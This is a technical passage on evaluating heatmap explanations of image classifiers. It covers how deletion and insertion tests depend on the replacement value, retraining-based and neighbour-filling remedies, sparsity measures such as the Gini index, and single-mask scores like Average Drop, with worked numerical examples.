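On the CNNs that Cohen and colleagues tested, the usual replacements ranked SmoothGrad first, a method that averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, while inpainting favoured Grad-CAM or FullGrad, another gradient method. They suspect that SmoothGrad had benefited from its scattered maps, because scattered holes disturb a network more. But inpainting may have the opposite bias, because the generator has difficulty with isolated pixels, and a compact region leaves enough space for a new object. The score also depends partly on a second map, which the method under test computes for the inpainted image, so each method affects its own score. The test works only for classes that the generator can draw.

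A generator without a class prompt fills the gap from its surroundings, so it may put back the feature that was deleted. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful map marks the snow, the tester deletes it, and the generator fills the gap with snow again. The class score hardly changes, so the faithful map gets a bad result.

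### How the replacement changes the ranking

Picard and colleagues tested how much the choice of replacement matters. They compared over 15 heatmap methods on a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, using more than 2,000 validation images and 11 replacements: zero, a random colour, the mean and median colours of the dataset, the mean colour of the image, two kinds of noise, two ways of shuffling pixels and two ways of scrambling the image's spatial frequencies. The methods' ranking by deletion score changed considerably with the replacement, so a researcher could choose one that makes a favoured method look best.

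Picard and colleagues ranked the methods by insertion score on 14,000 explanations, and this ranking was much more stable across replacements. However, about 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images. Insertion starts from replacement content alone, so the methods that score best are those that return the network to familiar input in the fewest steps. Picard and colleagues think this explains the stability. If so, the agreement between replacements reflects how the network recovers from unfamiliar images more than which map is faithful.

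About 80% of the deletion score came from images that were still close to the training data, because the curve is highest at the start, when most of the image is intact. Picard and colleagues conclude that deletion could be reliable with a replacement that erases information precisely. But a deletion test distinguishes two maps by how quickly the classifier's score falls, and that score can fall because the image no longer resembles the training data.

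### Why no replacement is neutral

The disagreement doesn't depend on the complexity of deep networks. Picard and colleagues show that it also arises for a linear classifier, whose score is

$$f(x)=b+\sum_i w_i x_i.$$

Here $x_i$ is the value of pixel $i$, $w_i$ is its weight and $b$ is a constant. The best order for deletion follows in a few steps:

1. Setting pixel $i$ to zero lowers the score by $w_i x_i$.
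2. The pixel stays at zero for the rest of the test, so an early fall lowers every later point on the curve.
3. The deletion area is therefore smallest when the pixels with the largest $w_i x_i$ go first.

For a linear classifier, the gradient of the score with respect to pixel $i$ is $w_i$, so multiplying the gradient by the input produces exactly this order. RISE, occlusion and integrated gradients also produce it here. Integrated gradients averages the gradients along a path from a reference image to the real one.

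Now suppose the tester instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to the pixel. The noise averages ½, so the score changes by $w_i/2$ on average. The pixel's own value doesn't affect this change, so the best order depends only on the weights, which the plain gradient shows.

A linear model with two pixels shows the conflict. Let $x=(0.9,\,0.2)$, $w=(1,\,2)$ and $b=0$. The plain gradient ranks the second pixel higher, while gradient times input ranks the first higher, because 0.9 is larger than 0.4. When deleted pixels are replaced with zero, deleting the first pixel first gives scores of 1.3, 0.4 and 0, and deleting the second first gives 1.3, 0.9 and 0. Gradient times input therefore does better on the deletion metric, because its order lowers the score faster.

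Picard and colleagues conclude that the plain gradient is optimal for added noise, but its order has to be reversed if the noise lies between 0 and 1. Such noise brightens pixels on average, so adding it to a pixel with a large positive weight raises the score, and starting with the smallest weight gives the lowest deletion area. The gradient's order is best if the noise darkens each pixel by ½ on average. In the example, it then gives scores of 1.3, 0.3 and −0.2, against 1.3, 0.8 and −0.2 for the reverse order. With noise that averages zero, every order gives the same average score. A weaker form of the central result still holds, because the best order depends on the pixel values under zero replacement but not under added noise.

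The same reasoning applies to any fixed replacement value $r$. Overwriting pixel $i$ lowers the score by $w_i(x_i-r)$, so a pixel that already has the value $r$ counts as unimportant. Replacing pixels with black, grey or white can therefore produce three different correct orders for the same classifier and image. Each test measures importance relative to its replacement value, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer one value over another.

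### A replacement made for each network

Picard and colleagues argue that the replacement should depend on the network, because an area that looks empty to a person may not be empty to a classifier. They also argue that it should not depend on the image, because it could then restore the information it was meant to erase. They therefore search for an image that produces zero activations in the penultimate layer, so that the logits equal the last layer's biases.

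The search uses MaCo, a technique for generating images that a network responds to in a chosen way. An image can be split into waves of different frequencies, each with a strength and a position, or phase. MaCo keeps the strengths at their average for the dataset, so that the result has some of the statistics of a photograph, and adjusts only the phases:

$$\varphi^*=\arg\min_{\varphi}\big\|f_\ell\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi})\big)\big\|_2^2.$$

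Here, $r$ is the fixed strengths, $\varphi$ the phases, $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ the conversion back to an image and $f_\ell$ the network up to its second-to-last layer. The search needs to run only once per network. The results for nine networks looked very different from one another.

In a plot of the two demands, the new replacement offered a better trade-off than the existing ones, erasing information more efficiently and staying closer to the training data. Picard and colleagues give no figures for the improvement and don't test whether the new replacement ranks heatmap methods more correctly. They acknowledge that the search may miss the best solution. The search also makes the complete image neutral, but a piece of it may not be neutral in the middle of a photograph.

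### Retraining after removal

Instead of looking for a harmless replacement, a tester can teach the classifier to expect it. Hooker and colleagues call their version ROAR, short for RemOve And Retrain:

1. Compute a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. Overwrite the most salient 10% of each image with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
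4. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and train five networks at each level to average out chance.

A larger fall in accuracy counts in favour of the heatmap method. The cost is 25 trainings per method and dataset.

Hooker and colleagues first checked the idea on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. They deleted the features in the worst order, with the 12 useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell early, as if the order were good. With retraining, it stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and deletion reached the useful ones.

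On photographs, three gradient methods that had seemed to work without retraining did no better than a random order under ROAR, and often worse. Those tests did not include Grad-CAM. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) did include it, but only on the small images of CIFAR-10 because retraining takes so much computation. Grad-CAM did slightly better than the paper's own method, InputIBA. The researchers suspected that this was because Grad-CAM's maps are smoother, and the difference disappeared when they smoothed the InputIBA maps.

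One objection to ROAR is that the retrained network is not the one the heatmaps explain. If the original network relied on a bird's beak and the retrained one learns to use the feet, accuracy stays high even though the heatmap was right. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant information can make a good ranking look bad until all of it is removed, which is why they measure accuracy at several levels of removal.

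The pattern of deleted pixels can also reveal the class. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) describe a classifier that must tell whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, so deleting the marked pixels leaves a hole on the same side, and a retrained network can classify the image from the hole's position. To measure how much the masks reveal, they trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only the black-and-white masks. Its accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for full images. Random masks contain no information about the class, which may help explain why some gradient methods did worse than random in ROAR.

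The shape of the deleted regions affects the result even when the regions are chosen without any information about the classifier. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, retrained networks on bird photographs after removing either scattered random pixels or one random rectangle.

| Share removed | Accuracy, scattered pixels | Accuracy, one rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
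| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Scattered holes have an advantage in an ordinary deletion test, as in the plant experiment in the previous section. Retraining reverses this advantage because the network can learn to work around scattered holes but can't recover a bird that is missing entirely.

Song and colleagues then blurred existing heatmaps without using the classifier. The blur improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, although it can't add information about the network. Some of the gain may be legitimate, because blurring can average out random errors in a noisy map, but the rectangles can't benefit in this way. Further blurring had an inconclusive effect on Grad-CAM, because its maps are already coarse. A high ROAR score for a class activation map may therefore be due in large part to its blob-like shapes.

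### Filling holes from their neighbours

Rong and colleagues proposed ROAD (RemOve And Debias), a remedy that needs less computation. It leaves the classifier unchanged and makes the deleted pixels hard to recognise. ROAD replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each diagonal one. If one direct neighbour has the value 0.3 and the other seven neighbours have 0.6, the new pixel gets 2.1/6 + 2.4/12 = 0.55. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, ROAD solves the equations for all of them together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't detect the exact averages.

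A common way to score the result combines both removal orders. Domeniconi and colleagues write it as

$$\mathrm{ROAD}=\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k\in K}\Big(f^c\big(X^{\mathrm{LeRF}}_k\big)-f^c\big(X^{\mathrm{MoRF}}_k\big)\Big),$$

where $f^c$ is the class score, $K$ is a set of fractions to remove, and $X_k$ is the image after removing fraction $k$ with either the least relevant (LeRF) or the most relevant (MoRF) pixels first. A higher score is better, and the composite metric ARCC uses it as one component. If a tester removes one, two and three regions in the four-region example, the correct order gives gaps of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.40, for a score of 0.433. Swapping A and B lowers it to 0.30.

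Rong and colleagues ranked eight gradient-based methods on CIFAR-10 by removing either the most relevant or the least relevant pixels first. When they filled the deleted pixels with a fixed colour and did not retrain the classifier, the two orders gave almost unrelated rankings, with a rank correlation of 0.01. Filling from neighbouring pixels raised the correlation to 0.58. It also made the rankings with and without retraining similar, with correlations of 0.84 for most relevant first and 0.94 for least relevant first, so they dropped the retraining and saved about 99% of the computing time.

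These figures show that the tests agree with one another more closely, but not that they are correct. None of the eight methods was a class activation map. Deleting the connected regions that such a map marks leaves large holes, and the middle of a hole is far from any original pixel, so the filling there becomes a smooth smear that may be easy to recognise. ROAD is also sensitive to the shape of the map. In experiments by Song and colleagues, blurring the heatmaps improved the result in 78 of 81 comparisons.

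### Combining both removal orders

Blücher and colleagues kept the usual replacements and changed the score. They started from rankings that contradicted one another. When the replacement came from random training images, integrated gradients ranked first of three methods if the most relevant pixels were removed first, and last if the least relevant were removed first. When a generator filled in the removed pixels, integrated gradients ranked last in the first test and first in the second.

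One study compared replacements independently of any heatmap by removing regions in random order and computing the area under the curve for the original class. A high area means that the classifier still recognises the image, and the study takes this as a sign that the classifier's responses are reliable. The choice of replacement typically changed the area by 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of regions, 0.055 for the network and 0.037 for the shape of the regions. But a replacement that erases very little also produces a high area, so the measure doesn't distinguish a classifier that handles missing content well from one whose input still contains that content.

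Their remedy, the symmetric relevance gain, takes the area under the curve when the least relevant regions are removed first and subtracts the area when the most relevant are removed first. Any replacement shifts both curves, and the subtraction cancels the shared part of the shift. In the four-region example, the gain is 0.6625 − 0.3375 = 0.325. With the blur that erases only half of each region, the areas rise to 0.806 and 0.644, and the gain falls to 0.1625. The gain still depends on how much the replacement erases, but for a classifier like this one, the ranking of the maps stays the same.

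Blücher and colleagues found consistent rankings with this score across 40 combinations of replacement, region and network. Picard and colleagues repeated the test with 12 heatmap methods and 10 replacements on a ResNet50, but the ranking still changed with the replacement. They attribute the difference to the earlier study's replacements, none of which, in their view, erase information strongly. Subtracting the curves is worth doing because it takes only a second run of the test, but it can cancel only effects that are the same in both orders, and a hole in the middle of an object may disturb a network quite differently from a hole in the background.

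### Fine-tuning on masked images

F-Fidelity, by Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), is a compromise between retraining the classifier and leaving it unchanged. The tester briefly fine-tunes a copy of the classifier on images with random parts deleted. These deletions don't come from any heatmap, so they can't leak the class, and the same fine-tuned copy can be used to test every method being compared.

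The test removes a random part of the region the heatmap marks, but never more of the image than the random holes covered in the copy's training images. For example, if those holes covered at most 10% of an image and the heatmap marks half of the test image, the test removes at most a fifth of the marked half. The change in accuracy shows how much the region mattered.

To check the metric, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to Grad-CAM maps, so they knew the correct ranking in advance. The table gives the rank correlation when the test removes the most relevant pixels. A correlation of −1 is perfect, and +1 means the noisiest map ranked first.

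| Test | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary removal | 0.81 | −0.97 |
| ROAR | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Random partial removal without fine-tuning | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | −0.60 | −1.00 |

On CIFAR-100, ordinary removal and ROAR nearly reversed the correct order. F-Fidelity did much better, though not perfectly. All four tests recovered the order exactly on both datasets when they kept the most relevant pixels and removed the others, so the errors come mainly from removing the most relevant pixels.

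The noise also broke up Grad-CAM's blobs, so the experiment changed both the quality and the texture of the maps. It doesn't show how well F-Fidelity would rank two smooth maps, such as those of Grad-CAM and Score-CAM. Like ROAR, though to a lesser degree, F-Fidelity also tests a different network from the one that produced the maps, and fine-tuning may change which features that network relies on.

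### Transformers can leave patches out

A vision transformer doesn't need replacement pixels. It splits the image into patches, for instance 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a list of numbers that includes its position. Its later layers can work with fewer lists, so a tester can drop those for the deleted patches, and the remaining ones keep their positions. A CNN can't do this, because its filters slide over a complete grid.

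Dropping patches avoids false colours and artificial edges. However, a transformer trained only on complete images may behave oddly when patches are missing, and their positions can still reveal the shape of the object. The test also can't rank pixels within a patch, and its scores aren't comparable with those of a CNN.

Using a vision transformer doesn't help if the tester still overwrites pixels. Picard and colleagues tested this with nine replacements and 6,000 explanations. The deletion ranking was as unreliable as on the ResNet50, and the insertion ranking was less stable.

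### Choosing and reporting replacement values

A careful tester should repeat the comparison with several replacements that have different weaknesses, such as the mean colour, a strong blur and values filled in from neighbouring pixels, and report the ranking for each. Averaging over replacements, as Schinagl and colleagues did with black, grey and blur, makes the result less dependent on one choice but can hide differences between the rankings. If Grad-CAM beats Score-CAM with blur but loses to it with the mean colour, the experiment doesn't show which is more faithful. The tester should also choose the replacements before seeing any results.

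For others to repeat the test, the description needs to state whether zero means black or the mean colour, how wide the blur is, and whether noise is added to a pixel or replaces it. It is also useful to report the class score of a fully replaced image. If that score is still 0.40, the replacement either leaves evidence of the class in the image or resembles the class itself.

Each replacement needs its own random control, preferably one that leaves holes of the same texture as the heatmap's. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* adds a control that suits class activation maps well. The tester selects a region with Grad-CAM, then deletes random pixels within it. Comparing the resulting curve with the one from Grad-CAM's own order shows whether the ranking inside the region matters, and comparing it with the curve from random deletion across the whole image shows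 whether the choice of region matters. Song and colleagues also recommend reporting how smooth the maps are, so that readers can see whether the best method simply has the largest blobs.

Developers who are still training their classifier can add images with random holes to the training data. They then test the same network that they deploy, and it has already learned to handle missing patches.

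## Measuring how concise a heatmap is

Deletion and insertion tests use a heatmap only to rank pixels, so they don't measure how strongly the map marks each one, whatever replacement value is used. In the four-region example, maps 1 and 2 both score 0.3375, although map 2 gives region B much less weight. Sparsity metrics capture some of this missing information by measuring how concentrated a map's saliency is.

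### One order, many maps

Gomez and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a single Score-CAM map of a bird. They multiplied its values by a constant and applied a softmax. A larger constant makes the strongest areas stand out and the others fade, but the ranking of the pixels stays the same. The resulting maps looked very different but had identical deletion and insertion scores.

With a constant of 5, map 1 changes from (1, 0.5, 0.1, 0) to (1, 0.08, 0.004, 0) after rescaling to the range 0 to 1. Only A appears to matter in the new map, whereas B appeared half as important as A in the original.

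### Five formulas

To measure the difference, Gomez and colleagues rescale the map $S$ so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1, and divide the maximum by the mean:

$$S'=\frac{S-S_{\min}}{S_{\max}-S_{\min}},\qquad \mathrm{sparsity}=\frac{S'_{\max}}{S'_{\mathrm{mean}}}=\frac{1}{S'_{\mathrm{mean}}}.$$

Map 1 has a mean of 0.40 and a sparsity of 2.5. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanations for object detectors, uses the same ratio.

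Other researchers report the mean saliency, often called complexity, as in the composite scores ADCC and ARCC. For a single rescaled map, either measure can be calculated from the other, but their averages over many images can rank methods differently. If one method's maps have means of 0.1 and 0.5, its average sparsity is 6 and its average complexity is 0.30. A method whose maps both have means of 0.25 has a worse average sparsity, 4, but a better average complexity, 0.25.

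The Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of wealth, takes every value into account. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, applied it to the absolute values of saliency maps. With the $n$ values sorted from smallest to largest, it is

$$G=1-2\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{s_{(k)}}{\sum_j s_j}\cdot\frac{n-k+0.5}{n}.$$

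The first fraction is a region's share of the total saliency. For map 1, the shares are 0, 0.0625, 0.3125 and 0.625, and the second fractions are 0.875, 0.625, 0.375 and 0.125. The products add up to 0.234, so the index is 1 − 2 × 0.234 = 0.53. A map with evenly spread saliency scores 0, and a map with a single active region scores $1-1/n$, or 0.75 with four regions. *H-Sets* (2026), a paper on how groups of pixels act together, reports the index alongside faithfulness.

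Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, measure complexity as the entropy of the same shares $p_i$:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i.$$

Entropy is 0 when one region has all the saliency and $\ln n$ when all regions have the same amount. The last formula compares the sum of the absolute values (the L1 norm) with the square root of the sum of their squares (the L2 norm):

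$$1-\frac{\lVert s\rVert_1}{\sqrt{n}\,\lVert s\rVert_2}.$$

The table applies all five to the two maps. The last column is for a map that reproduces the true contributions (0.45, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05), rescaled to (1, 0.5, 0.25, 0).

| Measure | More concise if | Map 1 | Map 2 | True contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum over mean | higher | 2.50 | 3.08 | 2.29 |
| Mean saliency | lower | 0.40 | 0.325 | 0.44 |
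| Gini index | higher | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Entropy (nats) | lower | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 1 − L1/(√n L2) | higher | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.24 |

Every formula ranks map 2 first and the true contributions last. In this example, a developer who chose the map with the best sparsity score would pick the one that misrepresents region B the most.

### What moves the number

Hurley and Rickard (2008) checked 15 measures of sparsity against six requirements in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, a signal-processing study. Sparsity should fall when part of a large value is moved to a smaller one, or when a constant is added to every value. Multiplying all values by a constant or copying the whole set should leave sparsity unchanged. Sparsity should rise when one value grows very large, or when zeros are added to the set. Only the Gini index met all six requirements.

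The ratio of maximum to mean was not among the 15, and it fails the requirement about moving saliency. The maps (1, 0.5, 0.1, 0) and (1, 0.3, 0.3, 0) both score 2.5, while the Gini index falls from 0.53 to 0.47.

**Outliers.** Suppose a map has 100 cells, 20 with the value 1 and the rest empty, and noise gives one of the empty cells a value of 10.

| Measure | 20 equal cells | With the outlier | Effect of copying every cell |
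|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum over mean | 5.0 | 33.3 | none |
| Mean saliency after rescaling | 0.20 | 0.03 | none |
| Gini index | 0.80 | 0.85 | none |
| Entropy (nats) | 3.00 | 2.63 | rises |
| 1 − L1/(√n L2) | 0.55 | 0.73 | none |

All five measures indicate greater concentration with the outlier, as Hurley and Rickard require. But that one cell increases the ratio of maximum to mean almost sevenfold, while the Gini index barely changes. Isolated extreme pixels are more common in gradient maps than in CAMs, which interpolation smooths, so the ratio can overstate how concise gradient maps are relative to CAMs.

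**Rescaling.** Dividing a map by its maximum changes only the mean, but subtracting the minimum can change the result of every formula. If every value of map 1 rises by 1, the Gini index falls from 0.53 to 0.15, and subtracting the minimum restores it. Most CAMs already have a minimum of zero because of ReLU. RISE averages random masks, so its maps usually have some saliency everywhere, and their score depends heavily on whether the minimum is subtracted.

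Negative values cause a larger discrepancy. Suppose a map has one cell at 1, one at −1 and 98 at zero. Its absolute values have a Gini index of 0.98, close to the maximum. Gomez and colleagues' rescaling changes the 98 zeros to 0.5, so the ratio of maximum to mean is only 2.

**Enlargement.** Copying each cell of a 7 by 7 map into a 32 by 32 block of pixels adds ln 1,024, or 6.93, to the entropy, so entropies are comparable only between maps of the same size. The Hoyer measure, a close relative of the L1/L2 formula, also depends on size. It divides $\sqrt{n}-\lVert s\rVert_1/\lVert s\rVert_2$ by $\sqrt{n}-1$, and for map 1 it falls from 0.57 to 0.38 when each region is replaced by four identical ones. Of the six requirements, the Hoyer measure failed only the one on copying.

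In practice, enlarging a heatmap involves interpolating between cells instead of copying them, which blurs their edges. A 7 by 7 map with one active interior cell has a Gini index of 0.98. Linear interpolation spreads that cell over four times the area and lowers the index to about 0.96.

The ratio of a heatmap's maximum to its mean depends on the feature map's resolution, since a map with more cells can mark a small detail more tightly. If only one cell is active, the ratio is 49 on the 7 by 7 maps of a ResNet50 and 196 on the 14 by 14 maps of a VGG16. This difference comes from the network's layout, so comparisons of heatmap methods need to use the same network and layer.

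Adding four empty regions to map 1 raises its Gini index from 0.53 to 0.77, so a photograph with a wide, irrelevant background tends to get a sparser map than a close-up of the same object. Chalasani and colleagues had this problem with handwritten digits, where most of each image is black and even an ordinary network can get a high index. They therefore reported the change in the index relative to that network instead of the index itself.

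### Checking the values against the classifier

None of these formulas uses the classifier. To find out whether the values mean anything, Gomez and colleagues proposed two further metrics. Deletion correlation works as follows:

1. Remove the regions in order of saliency, as in a deletion test.
2. Record how far the class score falls at each step.
3. Compute the linear correlation between these falls and the saliency of the regions removed.

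Insertion correlation does the same with the increases in the score as regions are restored to a blurred image. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of numbers lie on a straight line, and 0 means no linear relationship.

In the four-region example, the falls are 0.45, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05. Their correlation with the saliency values is 0.99 for map 1 and 0.95 for map 2, so the map whose values are closer to the truth does better on this metric. Gomez and colleagues call a map perfectly calibrated if a region with twice the saliency has twice the effect on the score. The metric is meant to measure this property but is less strict. The rescaled true contributions have a correlation of 1 even though they give region D no saliency and D contributes a ninth as much as A.

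The results of their 2022 benchmark, on a ResNet50 that classifies birds, were as follows:

| Method, sparsest first | Maximum over mean | Deletion correlation | Insertion correlation | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation-CAM | 8.54 | 0.36 | −0.04 | 0.0215 | 0.26 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 6.73 | 0.35 | −0.07 | 0.0161 | 0.21 |
| RISE | 6.63 | 0.57 | −0.11 | 0.0279 | 0.18 |
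| Score-CAM | 5.96 | 0.32 | −0.05 | 0.0207 | 0.27 |
| Grad-CAM | 5.28 | 0.35 | −0.12 | 0.0286 | 0.16 |

RISE had by far the best deletion correlation but did worse than every method except Grad-CAM on the ordinary deletion and insertion tests. Sparsity didn't predict the other results well either. Ablation-CAM had the sparsest maps, but Grad-CAM++ did best on deletion and Score-CAM did best on insertion.

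The insertion correlations are all close to zero. Gomez and colleagues concluded that the saliency values reflected the effect on the class score no better than random values would. They added that this doesn't make the methods unsatisfactory, because they weren't designed for calibration.

The order of the steps may also be responsible. Suppose a classifier gives a high score only when regions A, B and C are all visible. On deletion, the score falls entirely at the first step, when A disappears, and map 1 gets a correlation of 0.88. On insertion, the score rises entirely at the third step, when C returns, and the same map gets −0.44. The three regions are equally necessary, so both correlations mostly reflect when the score changed. A network that recognises a bird only after much of it has returned would produce low insertion correlations even for a good map. A deletion correlation can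 also be positive simply because the score collapses early, so a useful control would be to shuffle the map's values among the regions and repeat the test.

Bhatt and colleagues avoid this dependence on order. For their faithfulness measure, they replace many random sets of pixels, all the same size, starting from the intact image each time. They then correlate each set's total saliency with the fall in the score. In the four-region example, the correlation is again 0.99 for map 1 and 0.95 for map 2. On real images, the test still needs a replacement value, and random sets of single pixels leave scattered holes that don't match the coarse grid of a CAM.

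Concision can also be measured using the classifier's performance. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) describes effective complexity, the smallest number of important features that must be kept for the expected loss in performance to stay within a chosen tolerance. If the score in the example may fall by at most 0.25, keeping A and B is enough, because they give a score of 0.75. With a tolerance of 0.10, C must be kept as well. A map can't score better on this measure by leaving out evidence that the classifier needs, but, like the deletion test, the measure doesn't distinguish map 1 from map 2.

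### Concise maps with weaker evidence

In *NObSP*, Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026) compared sparsity with a deletion test on several networks. They introduced a CAM method that estimates each feature map's separate contribution to the logit, and compared it with Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM on small photographs and images of skin lesions. Their deletion test divides the image into patches, blacks them out or sets them to the mean colour (zero after preprocessing) in ten steps, and averages the relative drop in the class score. Higher scores are better. They chose patches because a pixel-level correlation test had given results near zero for every method.

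Eigen-CAM produced the sparsest maps in every configuration. Its sparseness averaged 0.69 over the nine combinations of network and dataset for which the paper lists this metric, compared with 0.45 for Grad-CAM. But Eigen-CAM had the lowest average on the deletion test over 12 combinations, at 0.582, while Grad-CAM had the highest, at 0.614. The gap is small but fairly consistent, since Eigen-CAM came last in ten of the 12.

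Eigen-CAM came third of the four methods with an EfficientNet-B0 on the skin images, and first with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where it scored 0.647 against 0.629 for Grad-CAM. Its maps for that ResNet-18 were also much sparser than Grad-CAM's (0.617 against 0.258). A concise map can therefore be the more faithful one, but you can't tell from sparsity alone when it is. Eigen-CAM doesn't use the class score, so its maps concentrate on whatever dominates the feature maps, and they score well when this happens to be the evidence for the predicted class.

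Caicedo and colleagues print the L1/L2 formula for sparseness but computed their results with version 0.6.0 of Quantus, a software library of explanation metrics. The Quantus documentation defines sparseness as the Gini index of the absolute values, so the published sparseness figures are probably Gini indices. For map 1, the two measures would give different values, 0.53 and 0.29.

The two formulas can even rank maps in opposite orders. A map with 40 equal nonzero cells out of 100 has a Gini index of 0.60 and an L1/L2 score of 0.37. A map with one cell at 1 and the other 99 at 0.05 has a Gini index of only 0.16 but an L1/L2 score of 0.47. Eigen-CAM's lead is large and appears in every configuration, so it would probably hold under a different formula, but closer comparisons might not. The *Sparseness* metric in Xplique, another library, also uses the Gini index but averages colour channels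 first, which is another detail to check before comparing results from different software.

Grad-CAM's sparseness was between 0.235 and 0.289 on CIFAR-10 and between 0.404 and 0.624 on the other two datasets. Image size may also explain part of this difference, because the networks received CIFAR-10 images 32 or 128 pixels wide and the others at 224 pixels, which could have made the CIFAR-10 feature maps coarser.

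One attempt to tie concision to evidence is the Compact Activation Score, which Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025), in *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability*, define as

$$\xi=C\times\frac{P_T}{P_A}.$$

Here $C$ is the share of the class activation that the map retains, $P_T$ is the number of cells in the feature map and $P_A$ is the number of cells with a non-zero value in the map. A map that retains 60% of the activation in 10% of the cells scores 6. On bird photographs with a ResNet-50, Score-CAM scored lowest of the three standard CAM methods (3.95, against 4.50 for Grad-CAM++ and 4.58 for Grad-CAM), although it had the best insertion result.

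The score can still be high for very small maps. On a 7 by 7 grid, a map that marks only one cell, containing a fifth of the activation, would score 9.8, above the 9.53 that Zhang and colleagues report for their own method in that test. The score also counts a barely active cell as fully marked. Hurley and Rickard criticise such counts as unsuitable for noisy data because a tiny value has the same effect as a large one.

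### When concision is worth having

One reason to prefer a concise heatmap is that it is easier to understand. Bhatt and colleagues point out that an explanation that uses every feature may be faithful but still too complex to understand. *Explaining What Machines See* argues that a focused map takes less mental effort to read. A map that marks the whole picture also gives a developer little idea of where to look for a fault.

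Chalasani and colleagues also argue that features that are irrelevant or only weakly relevant should receive almost no saliency. If a method spreads noise over the background, removing the noise makes the map both more concise and more accurate. The Gini index can't confirm that the noise was removed, because it doesn't depend on which pixels keep their saliency. According to Xplique's documentation, the metric needs neither the model nor the target class.

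Changing the classifier can also make maps sparser. Chalasani and colleagues trained networks on images with small alterations designed to cause errors, a technique called adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, this raised the average Gini index of integrated-gradients maps by 0.081 and lowered accuracy by 0.57 percentage points. Both sets of maps were made with the same method, so the gain doesn't show which method is better.

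Concision is the wrong goal when the evidence is spread across the image. In *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of satellite and aerial images, an occlusion map of a forest scene marked most of the pixels as relevant and scored only 0.08 for sparseness, but it was easy to interpret. The study contrasts this map with one that scored 0.47, made by layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score back through the network to the pixels. The study concludes that complexity metrics can underrate good explanations.

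The formulas also ignore where the values are. Randomly scattering the pixels of a compact blob across the image would make the heatmap much harder to read but leave all five measures unchanged. An entropy score may therefore differ from what people mean by complexity, as *What Makes a Good Explanation?* warns. In experiments in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a different measure of complexity also failed to explain why heatmaps didn't help people on ImageNet.

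Leaving out evidence can easily improve a heatmap's score. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on explaining why a classifier chose one class over another, found that integrated gradients with a reference image of zeros had a Gini index comparable to those of the top methods. The researchers suspected that wrongly hiding key features had helped its score. Integrated gradients multiplies the averaged gradient by the difference between a pixel and the reference, so a pixel that matches the reference gets no saliency, however important it is.

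In the four-region example, a map that marks only region D has a Gini index of 0.75, the highest possible for four regions, although D contributes least to the score. An empty map has a mean saliency of 0, which counts as perfect, while the other formulas divide by zero. Grad-CAM can produce an empty map when the weighted sum is negative everywhere, because ReLU sets negative values to zero. A study should therefore state how many maps were empty and whether the averages include them.

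Sparsity is most useful for choosing between maps that score about equally well on a faithfulness test with the same images and network. Even then, the more concise map may exaggerate the strongest region, as map 2 does. The tester should therefore also compare each region's saliency value with the measured effect of removing that region.

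## Single-mask scores and composite scores

A quicker kind of test multiplies each pixel by its saliency, which darkens low-saliency areas, and runs the classifier once on the result. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, notes that many recent CAM papers evaluate their maps this way. Scientists also use these scores to choose a method. *Visualizing convolutional neural network for classifying gravitational waves from core-collapse supernovae* (2023) compares three CAM methods on two such scores and selects Score-CAM.

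### One masked image

Chattopadhyay and colleagues introduced Average Drop together with Grad-CAM++. It is the percentage of the class score that disappears when the classifier sees only the masked image:

$$\mathrm{AD}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\max(0,\;s_i-o_i)}{s_i}.$$

Here $s_i$ is the class score of the intact image $i$, $o_i$ is the score of the same image after masking, and $N$ is the number of images. Lower values are better, and a rise in the score counts as a drop of zero.

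In the four-region example, map 1 leaves region A at full brightness, B at half and C at a tenth. The score then falls from 0.95 to 0.64, a drop of 33%. The table also includes a map of the true contributions, (1, 0.5, 0.25, 0), and a map of all ones.

| | Map 1 | Map 2 | True contributions | All ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the masked image | 0.64 | 0.565 | 0.6625 | 0.95 |
| Average Drop (lower is better) | 33% | 41% | 30% | 0% |
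| Average Drop in Deletion (higher is better) | 62% | 54% | 64% | 95% |

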